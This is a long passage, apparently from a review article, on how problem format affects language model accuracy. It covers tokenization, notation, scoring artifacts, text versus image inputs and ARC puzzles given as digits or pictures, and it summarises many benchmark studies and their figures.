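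That makes sense if the hard part is turning the story into an equation, because the model still has to do that before code can solve it. Code also adds a new way to fail, and most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors in the code condition came from breaking the formatting rules for its reply. A reasoning budget, by contrast, gives a model room to work on the translation, which is probably why it helped so much with the invented family words.

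### Why one notation might be harder than another

One candidate explanation is the way text becomes tokens. Suppose that a model's software cuts numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left, and that the model has to add 1234567 and 89012. It receives these pieces:

```
123 | 456 | 7
890 | 12
```

The last piece of the first number holds only the units, while the last piece of the second holds the tens and units. No piece in one number covers the same columns as a piece in the other, so the model can't simply add them in pairs. With commas, the pieces line up from the right:

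```
1 | 234 | 567
     89 | 012
```

In the second form, 567 + 012 = 579 and 234 + 89 = 323, which gives 1,323,579. This takes less work than the first form, although the numbers are the same.

Letters raise a similar problem. If "strawberry" is split into the tokens str, aw and berry, a model must have learned which letters each token contains to count the r's directly. It can instead spell the word out with spaces, so that each letter becomes a separate token, or write a line of code. Difficulties caused by tokenization should therefore be among the easiest to remove with a reasoning budget or code.

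It is unclear how much tokenization contributes to the effects above. Changing capitalization usually changes the tokens, and in one task that Sclar and colleagues tested, replacing "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" with lower-case labels raised accuracy by 10 points. But lower-case labels may be more common in training data, which could also explain the gain. None of the three 2026 experiments on circuits, families and algebra changed only the tokens.

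A model may also do better with a notation that it has met more often in training. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) works around this possibility by having a model write each argument as a formula in LaTeX, a very common typesetting language, and having a separate program convert the formula into the specialised syntax of a theorem prover. The circuit and family results fit this explanation, since netlists resemble real hardware code and words like "wug" are rare by design, but nobody counted how often these notations occur in training data. Sclar and colleagues also found that the formats that worked well for one model correlated only weakly with those that worked well for another. This counts against frequency as the main cause, because models trained on much the same internet text should then find the same formats easy.

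A third possible explanation is the distance between related items in the prompt. Yang and colleagues suggest that Petri nets are hard because the entry for one gate may depend on entries far away, but their results don't clearly support this. Both models did better with the Boolean expression, which lists the input values once at the top, than with the nested tree, which prints each value next to the input's name. Prompt length doesn't explain the scores either. Both models did better with the plain English version than with the dataflow version, even though the English version used more than twice as many tokens. A proper test of distance would move related items further apart without changing the notation.

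Yang and colleagues also averaged Qwen3-32B's internal states over the whole prompt for each puzzle. The averages formed 15 tight clusters, one for each notation, and format accounted for 96.8 per cent of the variation in the final layer. They conclude that the model never forms a shared representation of the different versions of a puzzle. But the clusters were just as distinct at layer 0, before the model had done any processing, because prompts made up of different symbols have different averages. Averaging over every token could also hide a shared representation at the few positions where the model computes the answer.

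Sclar and colleagues offer somewhat better evidence from LLaMA-2-7B, whose accuracy tended to vary more between formats when a simple classifier could more easily identify the format from the model's internal state. The correlation was moderate (0.42 with one example in the prompt and 0.56 with five), and it doesn't show which causes which.

### Wrong answers and unreadable ones

All these explanations assume that the model really got the problem wrong. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that the fault often lies in the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions unrelated to the ARC puzzles, the small model Gemma-2 scored from 25 to 90 per cent under a standard automatic scoring method, depending on the template. When another model instead judged whether each answer meant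 the same as the correct one, the standard deviation between templates fell from 28 points to half a point.

In an extreme case from *Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026), Microsoft's Phi-4 usually put formatting marks before its answer when the prompt required JSON, a standard data format. The scoring program could read only 2.8 per cent of the replies, so Phi-4 scored 0.7 per cent. Across four models and seven benchmarks, accuracy closely followed the share of answers that the program could read.

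Even with good scoring, wording affects individual answers. Hua and colleagues had people check Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The model was either right with all 12 prompt templates or wrong with all 12 on only 52 per cent of the questions. The average score stayed steady because the gains and losses largely cancelled out. Some of the variation probably comes from guessing, since the questions are hard and multiple-choice.

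A more important limit is that Hua and colleagues changed the instructions and the layout of the answer options but not the problem itself. Their argument is a strong reply to much of the early work on punctuation and templates. It applies less to problems written in a different notation, for which the 2026 results are mixed.

Scoring explains part of Qwen3.8-27B's gap between the English family puzzles and those with invented words. The model gave an acceptable kind of answer to 394 of the 500 English puzzles but to only 253 of those with invented words. Counting only those answers, it scored 82 per cent in English and 57 per cent with invented words, still a gap of 25 points. The other three models gave an acceptable kind of answer at least 98 per cent of the time in both versions, so scoring can't explain the two Gemma models' gaps of 27 and 12 points.

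Yes-or-no questions leave even less room for scoring errors. *Same Formulas, Different Semantics* (Andrieu and Sileo, 2026) uses them to test models on modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. Whether a conclusion follows in this logic can depend on a background rule, so the problems come in pairs that differ only in the rule and have opposite answers. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so random guessing would earn 25 per cent and giving the same answer to both would earn nothing.

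Without reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra got 38 per cent of 50 pairs right when the prompt named the rules, 6 per cent when it spelled out what the rules meant, and 44 per cent when it used a formal notation for computers. Unreadable answers are unlikely to be the cause of the low score, because all of Terra's answers in the main test of 160 pairs were readable. A score of 6 per cent is far below what guessing would give, which suggests that Terra mostly gave the same answer to both problems in a pair. The drop to 6 per cent is too large to be plausibly due to chance, even in a sample of only 50 pairs.

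How unreadable answers are scored still matters for other recent models. In the same main test, Claude Sonnet 5 got 65 per cent of all pairs right, but 90 per cent of the pairs in which both its answers were readable. *LeanReviewBench* (2026), which has models check formal mathematics written in the proof language Lean, compares a simple prompt with a more structured one. For two of the six models, the simple prompt did better when unreadable answers counted as wrong, but the structured prompt did better on a measure that excluded them.

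### What stronger models still show

Leading models now perform well despite changes in instructions. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave models 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test with three kinds of prompt: a bare question, detailed advice on how to reason, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. GPT-5 scored between 98.6 and 98.8 per cent, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8 and 98.0 per cent. No prompt caused a large drop in accuracy, though with scores this close to perfect, the test could hardly have shown a large improvement.

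Models that otherwise score about the same can still score differently when their answers must follow a stricter format. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 89.3 and 88.7 per cent on hard mathematics problems when they could reason freely, but their scores diverged sharply under format constraints. Newer models still differ in which prompt makes them more accurate. In *LeanReviewBench*, GPT-6.1 Sol was more accurate with a simple prompt and Kimi K3.1 Pro with a structured one.

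The effect of changing the problem itself depends a lot on whether the model can reason before answering. Andrieu and Sileo found that switching on reasoning raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score from 4.4 to 88.1 per cent on the same prompts. They compared the three notations only on a small set of problems, and Terra answered those directly, so its scores don't show how much of the difference between notations would remain with reasoning. In the family puzzles, 512 tokens were enough to remove nearly all of the gap, but those puzzles need only a few steps. A model that has to work out which cells of a large ARC grid are neighbours may need far more tokens.

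A model can also be equally accurate on two formats but write more to solve one of them. GPT-5-chat solved every circuit puzzle both as a Boolean expression and as a netlist, but it wrote an average of about 1,070 tokens for each expression and 1,500 for each netlist, or 40 per cent more. This suggests that the two encodings are not computationally equivalent for the model.

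## What changes when a model gets the same problem as an image?

When a model gets a problem as an image, part of the problem may never reach the language model. A text prompt in an unfamiliar notation contains every symbol, so a model that can reason for long enough can work out what the symbols mean.

Most models that accept images consist of a language model with a vision encoder attached. Software first resizes the image and cuts it into patches. A patch of 16 × 16 pixels contains 768 numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The encoder, a neural network, turns each patch into a new list of numbers that also reflects the patches around it. A smaller network, the projector, then converts these lists into the form the language model uses for tokens. Text doesn't go through the encoder or the projector.

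Detail can be lost at several points. Shrinking an image can blur a thin line, and some models lose detail by merging neighbouring patches to save computation. An encoder trained to match pictures with captions may lose details that captions rarely mention. For example, it may encode the presence of coffee mugs but not their exact number. Even when the encoder keeps a detail, it may be in a form that the language model can't use.

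*SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with drawings of networks, in which lines connect labelled points. When a patch boundary fell close to where two lines crossed, models made serious mistakes about those lines and the points they connected.

If coarse encoding were the only problem, larger models and more visual tokens should eventually solve it. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) fits curves to the error rates of five series of models to estimate how far those rates would fall. On perception questions, 72 per cent of the curves fall to an error rate of 1 per cent or less, but 20 per cent level off at an error rate of 20 per cent or more. These are extrapolations, but they suggest that finer images would fix many perception errors and that some would remain.

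### A function as a formula and as a curve

*IsoBench* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gave models 1,887 problems, each as an image and in at least one text version. One task was to decide whether a function is even, odd or neither. The graph of an even function, such as y = x², is symmetrical about the vertical axis. A solver can test for this by checking whether replacing x with −x changes the formula, or whether the two halves of the graph match. GPT-4 Turbo was right 77 per cent of the time with the formula, 68 per cent with computer code for the function and 56 per cent with the graph.

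Averaged over mathematics, science, graph algorithms and chess, images lowered Claude 3 Opus's score by 28.7 points, GPT-4 Turbo's by 18.7 and Gemini Pro's by 14.9. But the image and text versions do not always contain the same information. For example, y = x² + 0.001x is not an even function, but between −10 and 10 its graph looks just like that of y = x², which is even. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that it can be difficult to recover the exact function from a plot. They checked by hand that the property in question was clearly visible, which makes the question fair even though the formula contains more information.

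The comparison also has a control problem, because replacing code with an image changes the notation as well as the modality. If a model does better with code, it may have trouble with images, or code may simply suit it better than other notations would, including plain prose. The network problems in IsoBench come in two text versions, so they show how much the choice matters. One version is a matrix of numbers that records which points are connected, and the other is a story, for example about whether someone can drive from one city to another. These are the average scores on the three network tasks:

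| Version | GPT-4 Turbo (% correct) | Claude 3 Opus (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing | 54.2 | 39.1 |
| Matrix | 58.6 | 62.8 |
| Story | 69.5 | 73.7 |

GPT-4 Turbo scored 15 points higher when the problem was given as a text story than as a drawing, but only 4 points higher when it was given as a text matrix. The overall averages use the story as the text version. Claude 3 Opus has a large gap between text and drawing with both text formats.

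Images can raise or lower a model's accuracy, depending on the model and the task. GPT-4 Turbo was better at telling whether a curve bends upwards or downwards from the graph (75 per cent) than from the formula or code (66 per cent). On the same task, Claude 3 Opus scored 91 per cent with the formula and 50 per cent, no better than guessing, with the graph. When GPT-4 Turbo counted the corners in a line made of straight segments, it was right 87 per cent of the time with the formula and 6 per cent with the graph. The answer was always two or three, so random guessing between them would have scored 50 per cent, and GPT-4 Turbo must have miscounted systematically.

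### Chessboards and sheet music

Tang and colleagues chose four fields in which people already use both a text notation and a visual one. A chess position can be a line of letters and digits or a picture of the board, and a molecule can be a string of symbols or a structural diagram. Music can be written as letters or on a stave, and a network can be shown as a matrix or a drawing. The test has 3,200 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing would score 25 per cent.

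| Field | GPT-5, text | GPT-5, image | Claude 4.1 Opus, text | Claude 4.1 Opus, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 71.0 | 74.6 | 80.6 | 71.8 |
| Chemistry | 91.0 | 75.8 | 94.5 | 85.1 |
| Music | 80.6 | 34.3 | 58.1 | 34.8 |
| Networks | 79.1 | 68.4 | 97.4 | 39.4 |

The effect of using images instead of text varies by task. GPT-5 did slightly better with a picture of a chessboard than with text, but was only a little above chance with sheet music. Changing the resolution, removing the colour or turning the pictures upside down changed scores by about 3 points at most, so the style of the pictures probably isn't what makes them hard.

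Chess notation is awkward as text because tokenizers often merge two neighbouring pawns, written PP, into a single token. Tang and colleagues gave each piece its own token without changing anything else. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 54.0 per cent this way and 54.2 per cent with the usual tokens. This is evidence against tokenization as the source of the difficulty, although the model had been trained on the usual tokens, which may have cancelled out any benefit from separating the pieces.

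GPT-5 gave the same answer to the text and image versions of 63 per cent of the questions. Two unrelated solvers with the same scores, who spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options, would agree about 53 per cent of the time. So the text and image answers agree less often than one might expect when a single model gets the same problems twice.

### Both versions at once

A solver who gets both versions could use whichever is easier. In SEAM, GPT-5 answered 99.9 per cent of the network questions correctly when it had both the matrix and the drawing, far more than with either alone. The smaller GPT-5 models improved by a similar amount. The reason is unclear, since the matrix already contains everything needed, and Claude 4.1 Opus scored 97.4 per cent with the matrix alone and slightly less with both.

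More often, adding the image to the text helps little. *Compose and Fuse* (2025) reports little or no improvement on IsoBench problems, and sometimes slightly worse results.

Adding a second version of a problem can still change a model's answer. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) gave ten newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, two of the IsoBench tasks with one version missing and then with both. The typical model changed 34 per cent of its answers when it received the missing version on problems about how much can flow through a network, and 7 per cent on problems about even and odd functions. When asked beforehand whether the missing version would make a difference, the typical model predicted no changes, which would be correct for a solver that handled both formats equally well. The models answered without extended reasoning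 in the main experiment, but two of them showed the same pattern with it switched on.

### The same words as a picture

One way to solve the control problem is to print a question's text as an image, which changes only the modality and keeps the notation the same. Tang and colleagues avoided this because they think it mainly tests whether a model can recognise symbols. In *Seeing Isn't Enough*, Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026) found a way to measure how much of the loss comes from failing to recognise symbols.

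They used MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, in three conditions. The model received the original text, an image of that text in black on white, or "extracted text". To produce the extracted text, the model first transcribed the image, and then it solved the problem from its own transcription. The difference between the text and image scores then splits in two:

text − image = (text − extracted text) + (extracted text − image)

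Lau and colleagues call the first bracket the perception-control gap. If a model misreads "less than or equal to" as "less than", the mistake will appear in its transcription and may make its answer wrong, so misreading should lower the extracted-text score. The second bracket is the reasoning-access gap. If a model does well with its own transcription but badly with the image, it was able to read the problem, so something other than misreading must have lowered its score on the image.

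| Model | Text | Extracted text | Image | Perception-control gap | Reasoning-access gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 45.1 | 44.7 | 37.3 | 0.3 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9 | 52.9 | 39.9 | −2.1 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.8 | 64.8 | 58.3 | −1.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.5 | 76.4 | 70.9 | −0.9 | 5.5 |

(The gaps are calculated from unrounded scores.) The models scored 5 to 11 points lower when given images, but almost all of that loss disappeared when they worked from their own transcriptions. Three models did slightly better with the transcription than with the original, perhaps by chance or because of small changes in formatting. The models' transcriptions were 90 to 97 per cent accurate. When Lau and colleagues made the images square, the models read them less accurately and the overall gap grew, but most of it was still a reasoning-access gap.

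One equation shows what can go wrong:

3²ˣ + 19 = 10ˣ

Qwen2.5-VL-3B solved the problem when it was given as text, trying x = 1 and then x = 2, which is correct because 81 + 19 = 100. When given the same problem as an image, it copied the equation correctly and rearranged it several times, but settled on x = 1, which is wrong because the two sides come to 28 and 10.

A model can also calculate correctly from an image but not give the value the question asked for. When asked which power of 4 equals 8, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly worked out from the image that the exponent is 3/2, but gave its final answer as 4 to the power of 3/2. When given the problem as text, it answered 3/2.

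### Able to read, or actually reading?

The extracted-text condition shows that a model can read the image when it only has to transcribe it, but the model may read less accurately while also solving the problem. Transcribing also gives the model a written copy to work from, so part of the reasoning-access gap could come from reading errors that a separate transcription step prevents.

Lau and colleagues tested something close to this by asking models to describe the image in detail before solving the problem, all in one reply. Qwen2.5-VL-3B rose from 39.9 to 52.1 per cent, slightly above its score with text. The other three models changed by less than half a point. Writing out what the image contains may therefore be enough for one model, but something else is holding back the others. (A description may also leave out details that a transcription would include.)

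Qwen3-VL-8B had correctly transcribed 133 (92 per cent) of the 144 problems it got wrong from images. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model transcribed 97 per cent of all the problems correctly, so most of its errors would fall on correctly transcribed problems whatever the cause. It also got about a quarter of the problems wrong as text. The drop in accuracy from 76.4 per cent with extracted text to 70.9 per cent with images is better evidence, because it compares the same problems in two conditions.

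Answer length doesn't explain the gap. Fu and colleagues noticed in 2024 that models gave more cursory replies to images, sometimes with no reasoning. But in the newer experiment, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 949 tokens for text and 985 for images, and the other models also wrote similar amounts for both.

Training can raise the image scores. Lau and colleagues' method, TIGER, uses reinforcement learning to train each model on images of problems it solved as text but not as an image. Qwen3-VL-8B's score on MATH-500 images rose from 70.9 to 82.4 per cent. Training on the same problems as text raised it to 79.3, so practice at mathematics accounted for much of the gain. For the other three models, training on images helped far more than training on text. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, for example, reached 58.8 per cent with images and 45.9 with text. Most of these image scores are higher than the same model's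 text score before training, but the text score may have risen too, so it isn't clear that the gap has closed.

Larger models lose less on MATH-500, though they have little room to differ because their scores are so high. On GPQA Diamond, the set of very hard science questions, the differences are larger:

| Model | MATH-500, text | MATH-500, image | GPQA Diamond, text | GPQA Diamond, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
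| Gemma 4 31B | 96.7 | 94.0 | 76.1 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.0 | 94.2 | 73.9 | 65.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 95.9 | 93.8 | 82.0 | 77.8 |

None of these comparisons also tested models on text extracted from the images, so we can't tell how much of the loss comes from misreading. Scientific questions contain formulas and symbols that may be harder to read than ordinary words.

### Steaming mugs and neon signs

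Unlike most pictures, a page of printed text can be transcribed without losing anything that matters. Many visual problems depend on the shapes, positions and numbers of objects, as an ARC grid does when drawn in coloured squares. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested models on simple tasks, including many of this kind. In one, the model is shown a group of coffee mugs and must count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

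Humanity's First Exam has 544 questions, of which 316 include an image and 228 are text only (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). The questions are grouped into 136 families of four closely related versions. The best five of the 18 models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. Those five averaged 85.8 per cent on a stricter measure, which gives credit for a family only if the model consistently solves all four versions over repeated attempts.

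Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers. According to Rojas, mistakes about position, direction or path made up 31 per cent and miscounted objects 23 per cent. Images appear in 58 per cent of the questions, so they would be involved in most errors even if they were no harder than text. The 73 per cent also may not apply to ordinary use, because each family of questions began with one that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries.

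Extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. On the family puzzles in invented words, by contrast, it removed nearly all of the gap. One possible explanation is that the image encoder loses details, such as the steam above a mug, and the language model can't recover them by reasoning for longer. The same result could also occur if the encoder keeps those details but the language model fails to use them.

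Other recent tests find similar weaknesses. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), which includes GPT-6 Astra, the best score on counting was 27.5 per cent, though the stronger models did much better overall. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributes 53 per cent of 8,573 failures across 24 models to perception, 41 per cent to inferences about things the picture doesn't show, and only 5 per cent to reasoning. The 5 per cent figure depends on how the categories are defined, since working out what lies behind an obstacle could also count as reasoning.

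Humanity's First Exam locates errors, but it does not pair each picture with an equivalent text, so it can't show how a model would have done on the same problem in another format. Some of its questions would be hard to put into text fairly. A list noting which mugs were steaming would remove part of the task, seeing the steam, and leave only the counting.

Diagrams in physics and geometry are easier to describe without giving away the answer. In *Lost in Perception* (2026), researchers checked captions for accuracy and then gave them to models. The models solved a substantial share of the problems they had failed before, which suggests that misperception had caused those failures. They still failed the rest, presumably because of their reasoning. This interpretation requires captions that describe the diagram without helping to solve the problem. When Fu and colleagues had GPT-4 describe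 the science pictures in IsoBench, its descriptions often included reasoning and extra knowledge that inflated the text scores, so one of the researchers wrote the descriptions by hand.

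## What happens to ARC puzzle scores when the grids are encoded differently?

An ARC grid can be written as digits or drawn as coloured squares, and both forms contain the same information. Researchers have given models the same puzzles in both forms, using the original 2019 set (now called ARC-AGI-1), the harder ARC-AGI-2 and several simpler sets of related puzzles. Models usually do far worse with the pictures, although people find the pictures easy.

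### Broken-up objects and large grids

Early work looked for the trouble in the text. Xu and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, gave GPT-4 50 of the easiest ARC tasks as text, and it solved only 13. They suspected that serialisation was partly to blame, because it scatters the cells of a shape through a long sequence. To test this, they made 1D-ARC, a set of puzzles in which every grid is a single row. In one kind of task, a block moves one place to the right:

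```
0 4 4 4 0 0 0   →   0 0 4 4 4 0 0
```

When an ARC puzzle's grid is a single row, the cells of a block stay next to each other when the grid is written as text. GPT-4 did better on these puzzles than on the two-dimensional ones. But a single row also has fewer cells and allows fewer kinds of rule, so the puzzles may simply be easier.

Xu and colleagues also kept the original puzzles and changed only their description. A separate program found the objects in each grid, and GPT-4 solved nearly twice as many tasks when given a list of those objects. But besides decoding the grid, the program grouped its cells into objects, which is part of finding the rule in many ARC tasks.

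Mikel Bober-Irizar examined the effect of grid size in his 2024 essay *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*. Models became much less accurate as the grids grew, while size affected people far less. A simple rule stays simple on a large grid, so the decline suggests that models have trouble handling the grid rather than finding the rule. It doesn't show whether they misread the puzzle or make mistakes when writing out a long answer.

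### ConceptARC as digits and as pictures

Beger and colleagues made a more direct comparison with ConceptARC, a set of fairly easy puzzles about 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, which makes 480 tasks. Three models from 2025 attempted every task once, with the demonstrations either as digits or as pictures, and with or without the option of running Python code. The human results come from an earlier online study that used pictures. These are the percentages of correct grids with a medium reasoning budget:

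| Solver | Digits | Digits, with Python | Pictures | Pictures, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | not tested | not tested | 73.0 | not tested |

Without Python, o3 scores 4 points higher than people when the grids are given as digits and 67 points lower when they are given as pictures. An evaluator who ran only one of these tests could report that o3 is slightly better or much worse than people at abstract reasoning, depending on the format used.

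The picture test differed slightly from the one people took, because models still had to answer in digits. They had to work out the grid's size and translate each colour into its number, while people could draw the answer with an editing tool. Some of the models' errors came from this translation, and they also often got the grid's size wrong or slightly misplaced an object. With Python available, such visual errors affected about half of o3's gradable answers and 77 per cent of Gemini's.

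Python probably helped o3 by letting it measure the picture with image-processing software instead of relying on its own vision. Without Python, raising the reasoning budget from low to medium increased o3's score on digits from 68.3 to 77.1 per cent, but its score on pictures fell from 6.7 to 5.6 per cent.

Strict scoring has little effect on the difference between digits and pictures, but it does affect one comparison with people. Claude often put brackets around its rows or separated them with commas, which counted as wrong. When Beger and colleagues accepted these answers, Claude's score on digits without Python rose from 60.2 to 72.5 per cent, almost the same as the human score. Its score on pictures did not change.

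The form of the answer may also explain some of the differences between concepts. In the "clean up" puzzles, the solver removes stray cells and has to reproduce the rest of the grid. People could copy the whole test grid with a button in the editing tool and change a few cells, while a model had to write out every digit. People got 89 per cent of these puzzles right, and o3, which was given the grids as digits and could use Python, got 47 per cent. In the counting puzzles, where the answer is often a single short row, people got 61 per cent and o3 got 80.

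However, the newer ConceptARC-100 does not show the same pattern. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles for the same 16 concepts and gave them to models as text. Their best model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 59 per cent on cleaning up and 33 per cent on counting, so the length of the answer can't be the only thing that makes a concept hard.

### Right grids from the wrong rules

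Beger and colleagues also asked each model to state the rule it had found, and graded these rules by hand. An "intended" rule captures the concept the puzzle was designed to test. An "unintended" rule fits all the demonstrations but relies on something other than that concept, and an "incorrect" rule does not fit the demonstrations.

In one task, the solver must find the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule for the digits was to list the values that occur least often, sort them and take the second smallest. Both rules give 5 for the row 2 5 8, but for 5 2 8 the correct answer is 2 and Claude's rule gives 5. Somebody looking at coloured squares would be very unlikely to think of Claude's rule, because colours have no obvious order.

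Beger and colleagues report the grades separately for correct and incorrect grids. Combining them gives these percentages of all 480 tasks for o3 with a medium budget:

| | Digits | Pictures | Pictures, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grid | 77.1 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Intended rule | 54.6 | 30.4 | 40.0 |
| Unintended rule | 28.3 | 5.8 | 18.5 |

When the grids were encoded as digits, o3 produced the correct grid much more often than it stated the intended rule, so its accuracy overstates how often it grasped the concept. With pictures, accuracy understates this, because o3 usually produced the wrong grid even when it stated the intended rule. The gap between digits and pictures is 71 points for correct grids but only 24 points for intended rules.

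The unintended rules worked less well than the intended ones on the test grids. With digits and no Python, o3 gave the wrong grid in about 39 per cent of the tasks where it had an unintended rule, compared with 3 per cent where it had the intended one. Beger and colleagues still do not consider the unintended rules errors. One could argue that a rule is good if it fits every demonstration, and nothing in a matrix indicates that the size of the numbers should be ignored.

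The last column of the table suggests that some shortcuts depend on having numbers to work with. When o3 could use Python on the pictures, its intended rules increased by about a third, while its unintended rules more than tripled. Python can turn a picture into a matrix, which would make the numerical patterns available again. Other explanations are possible, because a model that sees the grid more accurately will find more rules of every kind that fit. (In a later test by Beger and colleagues, GPT-5.2 also did worse on ARC puzzles when arbitrary symbols replaced the digits.)

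These grades describe what models tend to do, not a fixed strategy. When Beger and colleagues ran o3 three times on 48 of the tasks, its rule received the same grade all three times in only 54 per cent of cases. The grading also takes judgement, although four graders working independently on a sample agreed with each other 85 per cent of the time on average. A model may also not have used its stated rule to find its answer, even though the rule and the grid matched in over 90 per cent of the cases that could be checked.

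### How much better were people's rules?

Beger and colleagues conclude that people used the intended concepts considerably more often than the models did. When o3 received the grids as digits and could use Python, about 27 per cent of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7 per cent of people's. Excluding rules that were too unclear to grade raises the human figure to 9 per cent, which is a fairer comparison because almost all of o3's rules were clear.

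The difference looks smaller as a share of all tasks. People produced both a correct grid and a clearly intended rule in 54 per cent of their attempts, or 68 per cent if all the unclear rules are counted as intended. With digits and Python, o3 did both in 55 per cent, which puts people somewhere between 1 point behind o3 and 13 points ahead. The earlier study did not collect rules from people who got the grid wrong, so nobody knows how often they found the intended rule but made a mistake applying it.

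For 476 of the 480 tasks, at least one person gave both an intended rule and a correct grid. The three models together found an intended rule for 454 tasks when the grids were given as digits and 320 when they were given as pictures, counting all the settings in which their rules were graded. These totals show which tasks are solvable, but they depend on how many attempts each group had and don't measure how well a typical person or a single run of a model does.

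The wording of the rules is weaker evidence. People's rules more often contained words like "shape", "square" and "line", while the models' rules more often contained "row", "value" and "index". Beger and colleagues take this as a sign that models rely less on objects. But they left out the models' rules for pictures, because too few of the grids they produced from pictures were correct, so the comparison was between people who saw shapes and models that saw numbers. The difference in wording may come from the input format, since anyone who works from a matrix is likely to mention rows and values.

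The same problem affects the whole comparison of rules. People might also use numerical shortcuts if they were given digits, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. Their results are good evidence that a high score on digits doesn't prove that a model has the intended concept, but they can't show how much of the difference between people's and models' rules comes from the solver and how much from the encoding.

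### Describing each picture first

Wang and colleagues published a two-stage method meant to separate perception from reasoning at the ACL conference in July 2026. A model first describes each image in words without seeing the others, so the descriptions can't mention what the images have in common. It then receives all the images together with the descriptions and solves the puzzle. Wang and colleagues argue that any improvement must therefore come from better perception.

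The study used three sets of puzzles. Mini-ARC has ARC-style tasks on 5 × 5 grids. In Bongard-LOGO, one group of drawings shares a concept that another group lacks, and the solver decides which group a new drawing belongs to. In ACRE, the solver sees which combinations of objects make a board light up, then decides whether a new combination would light it up, would leave it dark, or can't be determined either way. GPT-4o attempted the first two sets, and the weaker LLaVA-1.5 attempted ACRE.

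| Puzzles | Images alone (% correct) | With descriptions (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | 8.1 | 20.1 |
| Bongard-LOGO | 62.0 | 73.0 |
| ACRE | 22.0 | 34.5 |

LLaVA-1.5's score on ACRE rose sharply to 82.5 per cent when GPT-4o wrote the descriptions. GPT-4o scored 93 per cent on its own, so most of the difference between the two models on these puzzles came from visual perception.

A description may help with more than perception. Wang and colleagues prompted the model to pay attention to the kinds of features people notice, such as objects, colours and shapes. Calling five cells "a green L" suggests that they form one object and that its shape may matter, which narrows down the possible rules. Xu and colleagues' lists of objects present the same difficulty. The descriptions also gave the model extra text to work from, and Wang and colleagues did not compare it with a model that wrote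 just as much after seeing all the images at once.

Wang and colleagues went through the models' working on 50 or 100 tasks from each set and assigned every failure to the earliest step that went wrong. Excluding the perception errors leaves the tasks in which the model perceived everything correctly. If the descriptions were supplying much of the reasoning, the model should fail fewer of those tasks when it has descriptions.

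| Puzzles | Reasoning failures, images alone | Reasoning failures, with descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | 5 of 11 correctly perceived tasks | 13 of 26 |
| Bongard-LOGO | 6 of 68 | 14 of 87 |
| ACRE | 6 of 18 | 7 of 25 |

The failure rate rose slightly on Mini-ARC and Bongard-LOGO and fell slightly on ACRE. This supports Wang and colleagues' claim that descriptions mainly help with perception. But the numbers are small, and the tasks that became readable only with a description may have been harder, which could hide some of the help that descriptions give with reasoning.

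The same figures weaken their broader conclusion that perception is the main obstacle. They attribute about 80 per cent of failures to perception, but a model that misreads a puzzle is never tested on the reasoning. On Mini-ARC, perception errors fell from 39 to 24 with descriptions, while reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13. GPT-4o still failed half of the puzzles it had perceived correctly. If that rate held for the rest, perfect perception would raise its score to about 50 per cent, a large improvement but far from a full solution.

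Beger and colleagues' results for GPT-4o point the same way. It got almost none of the ConceptARC grids right from pictures, but only 15 per cent from digits, where there was no picture to misread. (It could still have had trouble decoding the digits.)

### Nine encodings of the same grid

In *How Modality Shapes Perception and Reasoning*, Wen, Wang and Bilal (2025) compared four text encodings and five kinds of image, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They took one grid from each of five ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and asked the model only to describe it, including the exact location of every object.

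Each description started with 100 points and lost some for every feature it got wrong. The penalty was the feature's weight times the number of cells the model missed or wrongly added, divided by the number of cells actually in the feature. If a one-cell dot has a weight of 15, a description that omits it loses 15 points, but one that places it one cell too far left loses 30, because the model has missed one cell and wrongly added another. Scores can therefore fall below zero.

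Gemini did best with JSON, the usual ARC format with brackets and commas, averaging 86 points across the five grids. It averaged 71 to 78 with the other text encodings and 43 to 60 with images. Different text encodings led to different mistakes. When each row was written as an unbroken string after a row number, Gemini placed a green dot one column too far to the right. When columns were written this way, it placed two dots one row too high. In both cases it got the numbered row or column right but miscounted along the string.

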